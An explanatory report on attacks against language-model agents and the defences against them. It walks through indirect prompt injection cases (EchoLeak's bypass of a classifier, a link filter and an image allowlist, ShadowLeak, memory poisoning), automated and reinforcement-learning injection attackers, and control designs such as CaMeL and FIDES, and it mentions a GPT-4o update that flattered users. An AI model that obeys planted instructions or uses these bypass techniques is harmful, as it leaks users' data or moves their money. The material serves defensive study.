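Removing a subject from the training data need not prevent a model from learning to refuse questions about it. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, a model trained with medical tokens removed learned to refuse medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing many others. A model trained with whole medical documents removed did much worse, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

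In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also used medicine and added active suppression to filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that raised the loss on some of the medical documents the filter had removed. They then measured how many tokens of medical papers an attacker had to train on to match an unfiltered model's loss on such papers. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the attacker needed 100,000 tokens after filtering alone and 2.09 million after filtering and suppression. Suppression multiplied the tokens needed by about 3 in the smallest model and 20 in the largest, but 2.09 million tokens is still only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

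These numbers are far smaller than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, partly because the tests differ. A model can probably lower its loss on medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, well before it can answer questions about their content. The subjects, filters and model sizes also differed, so nobody can yet give a general figure for how much retraining a filtered model withstands.

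### Weights that nobody can recall

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could stop offering that model but could not remove the existing copies. A developer also cannot monitor how people use those copies, and anyone running one can switch off separate input and output filters.

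The best open-weight models are also not far behind closed ones. In "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?", Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) calculated from benchmark scores that the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average gap of four months since January 2026. Estimates vary with the benchmarks used, and *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 8–10 months on those with private questions, compared with 4–6 months on public ones. If a closed model gains a dangerous ability, its developer's safeguards may therefore delay wide access by only a few months.

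Some of these abilities already work in practice. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in October 2026 in which GLM 5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates.

### The case for releasing weights

Open weights let people run a model privately, adapt it and avoid depending on a few companies. The AI newsletter Interconnects also reports very large cost savings once an open model can do a given task. Researchers who study defences benefit too, because they need to inspect and alter a model's internals. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the best available. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtered and unfiltered models so that others could test the defence.

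Wallace and colleagues argued that gpt-oss could be released because it added little to existing risks. They trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars might. Across OpenAI's own tests, the further-trained model scored below o3, a closed model that the company had judged to be below its high-risk threshold. In biology it scored only slightly above other open-weight models. Those models had not received the same extra training, so the comparison may exaggerate what gpt-oss added.

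However, a small increase over existing models does not show that the total risk is low. If each developer compares a new model only with the latest open release, many small increases can add up. Casper and colleagues recommend studying staged releases, in which a developer first offers limited access and can still change the safeguards or cancel the release if people find dangerous uses.

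## How does text planted by a third party take control of an AI agent?

An attacker can plant instructions in an email or web page that an agent reads while handling a user's ordinary request. If the model follows them, the agent carries them out with the user's access, so the attacker needs no account on the victim's system.

### One sequence of tokens

The attack works because, as described earlier, the model has no separate channels for instructions and data. Software labels the parts of the context with markers before the system prompt, the user's message and each tool result. But *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) explains that only these markers separate the parts, and that the model processes an email in the same way as the user's request. Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in tool results, but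 like refusal, this is a learned tendency that the right input can overcome.

The comparison with SQL injection is imperfect. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the typed text separately, so that the database treats the text only as a value. A language model has no such separate input. A program can also check that a form field contains a date, but it cannot check free text against a fixed format, as Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak*.

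The comparison also fails because a database never needs to act on a customer's surname, whereas people use an agent precisely because it acts on what it reads. A user who asks an agent to pay a bill wants it to take the amount and account number from the bill. If a fraudster has forged the bill, the harmful part looks exactly like the data the agent needs.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the attack as indirect prompt injection. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the user. Greshake and colleagues hid instructions in web pages that Microsoft's Bing Chat could read from the browser's sidebar. In one test, the hidden instructions were to find out the user's real name without raising suspicion. The model came up with its own small talk, then offered the user a link with the name encoded in it. Bing Chat ended the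 session if a user typed a known jailbreak, but the same kind of text worked when Bing Chat read it from a web page.

### From an email to a data leak

An attack on an email assistant might go like this:

1. The attacker sends the victim a message that looks like routine business but includes instructions for the assistant.
2. Days later, the victim asks the assistant a question about work. The software searches the victim's emails and files and adds the relevant ones to the context, including the attacker's message.
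3. The model follows the planted instructions and picks out something private, such as a password or the terms of a contract.
4. The model writes the private text into a web address that belongs to the attacker, or passes it to a tool that sends messages. When any program requests that address, the attacker's server records the text.

Planted text can make an agent leak private data only if the agent has access to that data, is exposed to untrusted content and has a way to send data out. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents the leak, although a hijacked agent could still do other damage, such as deleting files.

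EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, had all three. Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails and documents. Researchers at Aim Labs, a security group, found that a single email could make it leak them. According to Reddy and Gujral, the attack had to get past several protections:

- A classifier screened incoming text for injections. The researchers worded the email as a request to its human reader.
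- A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them.
- A link leaks nothing until someone clicks it. The researchers used an image instead, which the user's program loads automatically.
- The program loaded images only from approved sites. One of these was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address passed to it.

The employee only had to ask Copilot a question that brought up the email. Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both published the details in June. Microsoft found no sign that anyone had used the flaw against customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5.

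EchoLeak was new mainly because it needed no click from the user. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection causing a data leak in a production system, but Willison had already seen similar leaks in about a dozen products.

Ravia (2025) warned in Aim Labs' own account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, that other assistants might have the same weakness. ShadowLeak, reported to OpenAI in June 2025, was a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. Hidden text in an email made the agent search the user's Gmail inbox and visit a web address containing what it found. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own computers might not have noticed it. Copilot had another data-leak flaw in 2026, this time triggered by clicking a link with instructions in its address. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft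 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* reports that Microsoft has fixed it and that nobody is known to have exploited it.

### Documents, tool descriptions and memory

Many assistants search a collection of documents and add the best matches to the context. An attacker who can add a document to the collection can write it to match questions that people are likely to ask. On the open web, the attacker can use the usual tricks for ranking high in search results. Greshake and colleagues also put instructions in the comments of a software package to influence the code that GitHub Copilot suggests. This worked in small examples but much less well in larger programs, where Copilot could fill the context with other code instead of the injected comment.

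An attacker can also plant instructions in a tool's description. The software normally places these descriptions in the prompt to tell the model what each tool does, so the model reads the instructions even if the agent never uses the tool. Hofer and colleagues mention ToolHijacker, an automated attack that tricks agents into choosing a malicious tool over a legitimate one.

An injection can outlast the conversation if the agent has long-term memory. Greshake and colleagues gave a GPT-4 chat program a place to store notes, then exposed it to text that made the model save part of the attack there. After a reset, the program behaved normally until the user asked it to recall the last conversation, when it read the saved instructions and followed them again. These test instructions only made it talk like a pirate, but in 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated an attack that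 stored data-stealing instructions in ChatGPT's own memory.

An injection can also spread by itself. In another of Greshake and colleagues' tests, an email assistant read a malicious message, looked up the user's contacts and forwarded the message to them. Assistants that read the contacts' email might then do the same. These tests used mock inboxes and 2023 models, so they show that such attacks are possible but not how often they would work on a current agent.

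### How often do injections work?

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a standard test of such attacks that simulates an office workspace, a Slack chat, a travel agency and a bank, each with working tools and made-up data. Each test case pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. The user might ask the agent to pay a bill in which the attacker has planted text to make the agent send them as much money as possible. The first version had 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, and pairing them within each setting gave 629 cases.

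After each run, a program checks the simulated accounts to see whether the money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. They record how often the agent completes the user's task without an attack, how often it does so under attack, and how often the attacker succeeds. The first two rates matter as much as the third because an agent that ignored every email would be safe but useless.

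In 2024 the attacks succeeded in less than 25% of cases against the best-performing agents. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task even when they tried it.

*AgentDojo*'s original attacks were fixed texts, but human attackers can adapt theirs. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times (3.2%). Participants saw a conversation with one gap to fill, such as the body of a marketing email. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a particular harmful action and then replied to the user without hinting at it. One task was to make an agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of a summary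 of urgent messages.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% |

Even Opus 4.5, the most resistant of the 13 models, failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. Participants knew the whole conversation and the exact action they had to cause, which a real attacker usually would not. The organisers had also asked companies to switch off their separate filters. However, participants could plant only one text and could not follow it up, so the competition did not measure longer attacks.

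Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who does not know which model a victim uses would therefore do better to develop the attack on the most resistant model available. One template presented the conversation as a simulation with a control panel. With small changes, it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

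Newer models are often, but not always, more resistant. The same set of attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, found that injections compromised 26.3% of runs with GPT-5 and 12.6% with the later GPT-5.4. The rate for the small GPT-5-Nano was lower than both, at 8.4%, but this may be partly because it couldn't carry out the attacker's task, as with the weaker models in *AgentDojo*.

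### Searching for injections automatically

The gradient search that finds jailbreak suffixes can also look for injections, but this is harder because an injection must make the model produce the right tool call with the right details, while a jailbreak often only has to make it start its reply agreeably. Hofer and colleagues compared gradient search with a method called TAP on 80 *AgentDojo* cases. TAP extends PAIR, the jailbreak method in which one language model writes attacks and another scores the results. It tries several injections at once and develops the most promising ones further.

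Gradient search succeeded in about 24% of trials against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, while TAP succeeded in about 45% without using the weights. Choosing replacement tokens at random worked about as well as choosing them by gradient, so the gradient gave little useful guidance. The gradient-based injections still worked fairly often on larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

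TAP succeeded in only about 5% of trials against GPT-5, but in 30% of the cases at least one of four separately developed injections worked. False claims of authority often fooled Qwen3-4B, while GPT-5 usually ignored them. The injections that worked on GPT-5 looked like ordinary payment details in a bill, or like a step the agent had to complete before it could do the user's task. A filter that looks for suspicious commands would have trouble detecting either kind.

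Reinforcement learning goes further by training the attacking model itself. Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, had an attacker write eight injections for each goal and gave each a reward r of 1 if it worked and 0 if it failed. Training then makes each injection more or less likely according to its advantage,

A = (r − mean of the eight rewards) / (their standard deviation).

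If one of the eight injections works, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The successful injection gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each of the others about −0.4. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the attacker learns nothing. This usually happens at first against a well-defended model.

Wen and colleagues solved this by training each attacker against an easy model and the real target together, with partial credit for beating only one. Their attackers succeeded on 98% of test cases against GPT-4o, 77% against Claude 4 Sonnet and 72% against GPT-5, where simple injections had almost never worked. Their benchmark is simpler than *AgentDojo*, giving the model a single piece of malicious data, so the rates are not comparable with Hofer and colleagues'. The attackers transferred better to some models than to others. The one trained against GPT-4o succeeded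 in 56% of cases against Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the one trained against Claude 4 Sonnet succeeded in 89% against GPT-4o-mini but never against GPT-5.

In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) instead gave their attacker, AutoInject, partial credit when another language model rated a new injection as more promising than the best one so far. AutoInject has only 1.5 billion parameters, but it succeeded in 58% of *AgentDojo* cases against Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 24% for the best fixed text. Against GPT-5-nano, the rates were 11% and under 2%. Some of this advantage may come from repeated attempts, since AutoInject could make up to 260 queries per case.

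It is less clear that reinforcement learning beats a good search. AutoInject's 42.5% success rate against Qwen3-4B is no better than TAP's when GPT-5 wrote the injections. Against GPT-5-nano, which is harder to attack, Chen and colleagues did find a large difference in the banking cases, where AutoInject succeeded 37% of the time and an evolutionary search with the same number of queries succeeded 14% of the time.

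These rates are not directly comparable with those of the human competitors, because the competition counted every attempt separately. If attempts were independent, a 0.5% success rate per attempt would give a 73% chance of at least one success in 260 attempts. People also seem to produce more varied attacks. Four different participants wrote the competition's four most widely reusable templates, whereas Wen and colleagues' attackers tended to settle on one strategy each. When the researchers added a reward for variety, the attackers often earned it by changing capitalisation or adding irrelevant text.

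## What prevents or limits prompt injection?

A developer can train a model to ignore planted instructions, or filter them out before the model reads them. Both make attacks fail more often, but neither has stopped attackers who adapt to the defence. The developer can also restrict what the agent can do, so that an injection achieves little even if the model follows it. This protects much better, but the agent then completes fewer tasks.

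### Training the model to rank its instructions

The instruction hierarchy, which researchers at OpenAI proposed in 2024, ranks the sources of text in a model's context. The system prompt comes first, then the developer's messages, then the user's, and then tool results. Training uses examples in which these sources conflict and rewards the model for following the higher-ranked one. If a user asks for a summary of a web page and the page tells the model to send an email, the model should write the summary and not send the email.

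To resist prompt injection, a model has to distinguish text from different sources, but an attacker can imitate the markers that separate the parts of its context. StruQ, a method that Sizhe Chen and colleagues published in 2025, reserves special markers for this purpose, and the software deletes any copies of them from untrusted data. The developer then fine-tunes the model on examples in which the data section contains an instruction and the correct answer does not follow it.

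SecAlign, by some of the same researchers, trains on pairs of answers. Answer a does what the user asked, and answer b obeys the injection. If p is the probability that the model gives an answer and p₀ is the probability before this training, the method minimises

−ln S( β [ ln(p(a)/p₀(a)) − ln(p(b)/p₀(b)) ] ), where S(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

The loss falls as a becomes more likely and b less likely than in the original model, and β controls how strongly training pushes them apart. StruQ only makes the correct answer more probable, while SecAlign also makes the wrong one less probable. Both still rely on a learned preference, and in 2025 Pandya and colleagues broke fine-tuned defences of this kind with a gradient attack.

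### GPT-Red

Adversarial training needs a supply of good attacks, and a model can overfit to a fixed collection. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe how OpenAI trained an attacking model and several defending models against each other. Each round works as follows:

1. The training program picks a task for the defender, such as a web search, and a goal for the attacker, such as making the defender upload a password.
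2. The attacker writes text for one tool result or a few unprotected files. It can test drafts on the defender and revise them.
3. The program checks that the attack stays within these limits. A rule-breaking attack earns nothing.
4. The program inserts the final version and lets the defender continue its task.
5. The attacker earns a reward if it reaches its goal. The defender earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task. Reinforcement learning then updates both.

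OpenAI trained GPT-Red against many defenders, because with a single defender the attacker tended to settle on one trick. GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, and its training took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. Early in training, it wrote crude commands to ignore previous instructions. Later, it learned to imitate the defender's private reasoning, so that the defender treated the planted text as its own conclusions. It also posed as an administrator to attack a real agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, and cut the price of an item to $0.50.

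OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In the scenarios from the public competition described earlier, GPT-Red succeeded in less than 4% of attempts against GPT-5.6, and the human competitors' attacks all failed when OpenAI reran them. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of attacks that typed fake reasoning directly into the chat, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. On types of task that OpenAI had excluded from training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks.

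GPT-Red supplied most of the test attacks as well as the training attacks, and it had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. An attacker trained further against GPT-5.6 might do better. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red was trained less on images, multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks, and that people may find kinds of attack it has not found.

### Detectors and filters

A detector is usually a small classifier that checks each tool result and blocks anything that looks like an injection. Some filters instead delete the suspicious part and pass on the rest. Another method, which takes less compute, keeps the text but marks it as untrusted or repeats the user's request after it.

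*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against an adaptive attacker. A language model writes an injection, is given the number of user requests it hijacked out of several, infers the probable type of defence and tries again. After only six rounds, this got past filters that had stopped fixed attacks. PIGuard, a purpose-built detector, let through none of the fixed attacks on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the adaptive ones succeeded. For DataFilter, which deletes suspicious text, the rate rose from 12.6% to 33.4%. Both filters still helped, since the rate without any defence was 52.4%. But the agent completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks with PIGuard or another detector, ProtectAI, because they removed text it needed.

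Detection also depends on what the user asks for. PIGuard missed 17.3% of attacks when the user spelled out the whole task and 54.2% when the user left the choice of action to a document, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. An injection in a to-do list can be just another item, with no unusual wording to detect.

### What a swarm of attackers found

Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, measured how well models resist prompt injection on their own. The Google DeepMind researchers switched off the external defences for Google's Gemini models and built 100 scenarios with simulated tools. In one, the user books a tutoring session, and the attacker wants the agent to record a particular blood pressure and heart rate in a health app. Nearly all the attacker's goals are this harmless, which makes it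 easier to see whether a model follows instructions in tool results. A model that has learned to avoid harmful actions might refuse to send out a password even though it still follows such instructions.

Eight teams of two agents search for an injection that works. They share notes and a ranking of the best attempts so far, and each team starts with a different strategy. Every attempt gets a score, with partial credit if it triggers a call to the right tool with the wrong details. Each agent has 20 attempts, for a total of 320. The table shows the share of scenarios in which no attempt succeeded.

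| Model under attack | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, all 320 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 3% | 1% | 1% |

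The last three are open-weight models. Two other Gemini attackers weaker than Argon also failed to break Argon within 150 attempts, although a second table in the same report gives 99.1% instead of 100% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Testing only against weak attackers would therefore have made Argon look almost invulnerable. As an attacker, Argon was better than the others at making the attacker's tool call look like a step the user's task required.

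The experiment shows that even the most resistant of these models still follows instructions in tool results when a capable attacker can keep trying. It doesn't show how often someone could steal data from a Gemini product. The attackers received a score and the model's response after every attempt, which a stranger sending an email wouldn't get, and wording that got a model to log a heart rate might not get it to steal data. On the other hand, steps that are harmless on their own can be combined into an attack, such as ransomware that lists files, encrypts them and deletes the originals.

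In a separate test, Kurakin and colleagues left the external defences on and used 80 cases from *AgentDojo*, where the attacker's goals are malicious. The swarm succeeded in 6 of them within 25 queries against Gemini 3.6 Flash, the weakest Gemini model in the table. The attacker was also weaker and had far fewer attempts, so the external defences may account for only part of the difference.

### One request through CaMeL

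Simon Willison proposed in 2023 that agents use two models. A privileged model plans and can use tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, builds on this by having the privileged model write its plan as a short program. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give an example much like this one. A user asks the agent to find Bob's email address in the "general" channel of the company chat and tell him that the meeting is at 3pm. The privileged model sees only this request and writes:

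```
messages = read_channel_messages("general")
email = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's email address", messages)
send_direct_message(email, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

Ordinary software then runs the program line by line. Suppose an attacker has posted a message in the channel telling AI assistants to forward the company's contracts. The quarantined model may well be fooled, but it has no tools, and the program has no line that forwards anything. The planted text can't add one, because the privileged model finished writing the program before the software opened the channel.

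A better attacker posts a message that gives the attacker's address as Bob's new one. The quarantined model returns that address, which goes into the variable *email*. CaMeL labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before the third line runs, a small function written in advance, called a policy, receives the tool's name, the values and their labels. If the policy requires a recipient from a trusted source, it blocks the call.

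It would also refuse if the address really were Bob's, because the label records only that the value came from the channel. The user would have to supply the address or keep it in a trusted contact list.

### What the protection costs

*SecureClaw* (2026) proposes a competing defence and reports a rerun of CaMeL on all of *AgentDojo*. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The rerun used an adapted version of CaMeL's published code, which may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage. Ma and colleagues also found CaMeL the most effective overall of the ten defences they tested, but on four of five models it reduced the number of completed tasks the most.

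CaMeL's policies seem to cause most of the drop in completed tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on *AgentDojo*'s banking tasks with two models. Without policies, it completed 67% of the tasks with one model and 71% with the other. With policies, it completed 37.5% with both, and every attack failed in the runs that finished. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that the drop will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code, but better planning won't help with a task that the policy forbids, such as paying the account named on a bill.

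Separating the two models provides much of the security by itself. In 97 of the 144 task-attack pairs in the banking tests, the attack needs a tool or file that a plan for the user's task would not normally include. The policies matter for the other 47 pairs.

Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, that can mark chosen pieces of untrusted data as acceptable, but only while it writes its plan, before it has read anything from outside. Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks with two of three models and 65% with the third. Attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file. Without permission to mark data as acceptable, the agent blocked this attack but completed fewer tasks.

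### Attacks that CaMeL does not stop

CaMeL's designers also accept that it can't prevent that kind of payment. If the user has told the agent to do whatever a document says, labels can't distinguish a forged document from a genuine one. For the same reason, planted text can make a summary false without causing a forbidden tool call.

The attacker may also influence which branch of the plan the software takes. If the program pays an invoice only when it is overdue, a false date in the invoice is enough to trigger payment. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that policies are especially hard to write for agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard. A policy can forbid sending money to a stranger, but the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen.

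Mistakes in the software can also make a defence less effective. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that disguise false values as part of a tool's normal output. The attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time without a defence, 25.0% with CaMeL's two models alone and 23.1% with its normal policies. The policies barely helped because the code dropped the "untrusted" label when the quarantined model extracted a value. A stricter mode, which also tracks how data influences the program's decisions, reduced the success rate to 0%.

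Garby and colleagues found a subtler leak, in which a program reveals a secret by *not* doing something. For example, a variable called *rich* starts as true, and the program changes it to false only if the account balance is low. If the balance is high, that line never runs, so *rich* isn't labelled as depending on the balance, even though anyone who sees its value learns that the balance is high. CaMeL blocks the simplest version of this leak but misses one that uses a second variable. The privileged model would have to write such a program, and an attacker who can only plant text has no obvious way to make it do so. The leak therefore matters more as evidence that label tracking is easy to get wrong than as a practical attack. Randori runs on software whose label tracking Garby and colleagues proved correct with the proof checker Lean.

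*SoK* (2026) notes that CaMeL's policies check one call at a time, so actions that are each permitted can still do damage together. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore check the whole plan before any of it runs. Their system can enforce a rule such as "never disconnect a computer from the network before the response team approves", and sends a plan that breaks the rule back to the privileged model for repair.

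### Labels without a fixed plan

Some tasks are hard to plan in advance because the next step depends on what the agent finds. FIDES, a design from Microsoft, plans one step at a time. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give every piece of data two labels, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result takes the more restrictive label in each case:

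trusted + untrusted = untrusted
{Ann, Ben, Cat} ∩ {Ben, Cat, Dan} = {Ben, Cat}

Two rules cover most attacks. The agent may take a consequential action only if trusted data alone led to it, and it may send data only if every recipient is permitted to read it. The second rule limits the damage even if an injection has taken control of the model.

Under these rules, an ordinary agent would lose access to most of its tools after reading one outside email. FIDES therefore puts untrusted results into variables that the planning model can pass along without reading. For example, to send a colleague a summary of three emails, FIDES has a quarantined model write the summary, and the planning model passes it unread to the messaging tool. The policy can require a trusted recipient while allowing an untrusted message.

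If the planner needs to know something about the hidden text, the quarantined model can answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no. With a yes-or-no answer, an attacker can influence only one bit. Costa and colleagues let a policy permit actions based on such an answer, which seems reasonable for sorting mail but less so for approving a loan.

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection in *AgentDojo*. Under the same enforcement, it completed 8% more tasks than a simple agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used o1, a reasoning model. FIDES doesn't prevent leaks through the choice or order of the agent's actions, because blocking these leaks would rule out too many tasks.

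### Permissions, sandboxes and confirmation

A developer can apply the same idea more crudely by never giving one agent all three parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta". The bank might let one agent read customers' emails but not send anything, and let another issue refunds but not read attachments. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues described several such designs in 2025. Willison quotes their explanation that these designs work by preventing the agent from solving arbitrary tasks.

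Progent infers from each user request which tools the agent should need, and restricts its permissions accordingly. In tests by Ma and colleagues, adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 7.7% of the time with Progent, and the defence reduced the share of tasks completed by at most 7 percentage points on the main models tested. Progent offers weaker protection than CaMeL but reduces task completion much less.

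A sandbox limits the damage an injection can do by running the agent in a separate virtual machine or container with restricted network access and no passwords or keys to steal. Willison endorsed sandboxing in August 2026 after Johann Rehberger tested a coding agent whose commands a classifier approves or blocks. The classifier let the agent start a malicious program, then blocked the agent's command to stop it. But a sandbox still has to allow the actions the agent needs for its job. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if the sandbox permits email, an injection can make the agent send private data in a message that looks normal.

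The agent can also ask the user before it acts. If it asks often, people stop reading the requests, which Costa and colleagues give as a reason to enforce rules automatically. An attacker can word the action so that it looks routine. Confirmation probably works best when the agent asks only about a few serious actions and the software, not the model, supplies the true recipient and amount.

### Can the flaw ever be fixed?

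The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully prevented. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* calls systems built on language models inherently confusable and says that no product can remove the risk completely. The NCSC compares these systems to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its legitimate access. The usual remedies for that problem don't work on language models, according to The Record's report of the advice. The NCSC therefore wants developers to assume some attacks will succeed and to limit what a hijacked system can do.

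OpenAI is more hopeful about training. Wallace and colleagues argue that each more resistant model helps to train a stronger attacker, which then helps to train the next model. They hope this cycle will let defences keep pace with attackers, though they write that robustness is far from solved. The two positions are compatible, since a defence could keep pace with attackers for years without ever stopping all of them.

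The swarm experiment supports the NCSC's caution. Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack from weaker Gemini models within 150 attempts, but not those from an equally capable attacker, so each new generation of models may also produce attackers that current defences have not faced. The experiment did not include GPT-5.6, and nobody has yet shown whether OpenAI's method would resist such a swarm better. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on training the model alone. A small failure rate may be acceptable for an agent that summarises public web pages, but an agent that can move money needs limits that still hold after an injection succeeds.

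## Which attacks have been used outside the laboratory?

Real attackers have fooled classifiers, tried to poison a spam filter and planted instructions for AI agents on websites, nearly always with simple methods. For several other attacks, the only public evidence comes from researchers, who either demonstrated the attack on a live product or ran it on their own models. The table gives the strongest evidence for each of the main attacks.

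| Attack | Strongest public evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion with simple changes | Real attackers | Masks at identity checks, blurred phishing pages |
| Evasion with computed changes | Demonstration on a live product | Google Cloud Vision |
| Poisoning with false labels | Real attackers, effect unclear | Gmail's spam filter |
| Backdoor planted through web pages | Laboratory | Language models that researchers trained |
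| Copying parameters | Demonstration on a live product | Last layer of OpenAI's models |
| Copying behaviour by distillation | Real use, according to US companies and agencies | Claude |
| Training-data extraction | Demonstration on a live product | ChatGPT |
| Jailbreak | Real attackers | A hacking campaign that used Claude |
| Prompt injection | Real attackers, results mostly unknown | Websites that ask agents for payments |

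### Masks, wigs and blurred logos

ID.me checks people's identities online, partly by comparing a selfie with an identity document. Vassilev and colleagues report that in the second half of 2020 the company found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the face checks it ran for US state agencies. The count is ID.me's own and covers only the attempts it noticed. People trying to claim unemployment benefits wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of someone else. In a later case, prosecutors said a New Jersey man had used wigs to get fake driving licences past ID.me. These were evasion attacks, but none of the reported methods involved calculating a perturbation.

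Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for calculated attacks. They found none in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, so they asked a security company for data from its working phishing detector. Some detectors of this kind check whether a page looks like a well-known brand's website, as Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*

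Apruzzese and colleagues identified 100 adversarial pages among those the detector was uncertain about. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, with no sign of optimisation. Vassilev and colleagues put the number of uncertain pages at 4,600, while Apruzzese's slides give 9,000 for July 2022 alone, so the share of adversarial pages is unclear. The sample may also have missed better attacks, because it excluded pages that the detector confidently accepted. An attacker can produce such a page by pushing its score well past the threshold, as Biggio and colleagues advised.

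### Tay, Gmail and VirusTotal

Vassilev and colleagues list three real cases of poisoning, though some fit the term better than others. One is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within 24 hours because users had got it to post racist messages. Some of those posts came from users telling Tay to repeat their words, which requires no training. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability but did not explain how much Tay had learned from its conversations, so this may not have been poisoning.

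The attacks on Gmail's spam filter are the best example of attacks used outside the laboratory. Elie Bursztein, a security researcher at Google, wrote in 2018 that spammers had reported huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate to mislead the filter. This is label flipping. He counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, but it is unclear whether any of them changed the filter for long.

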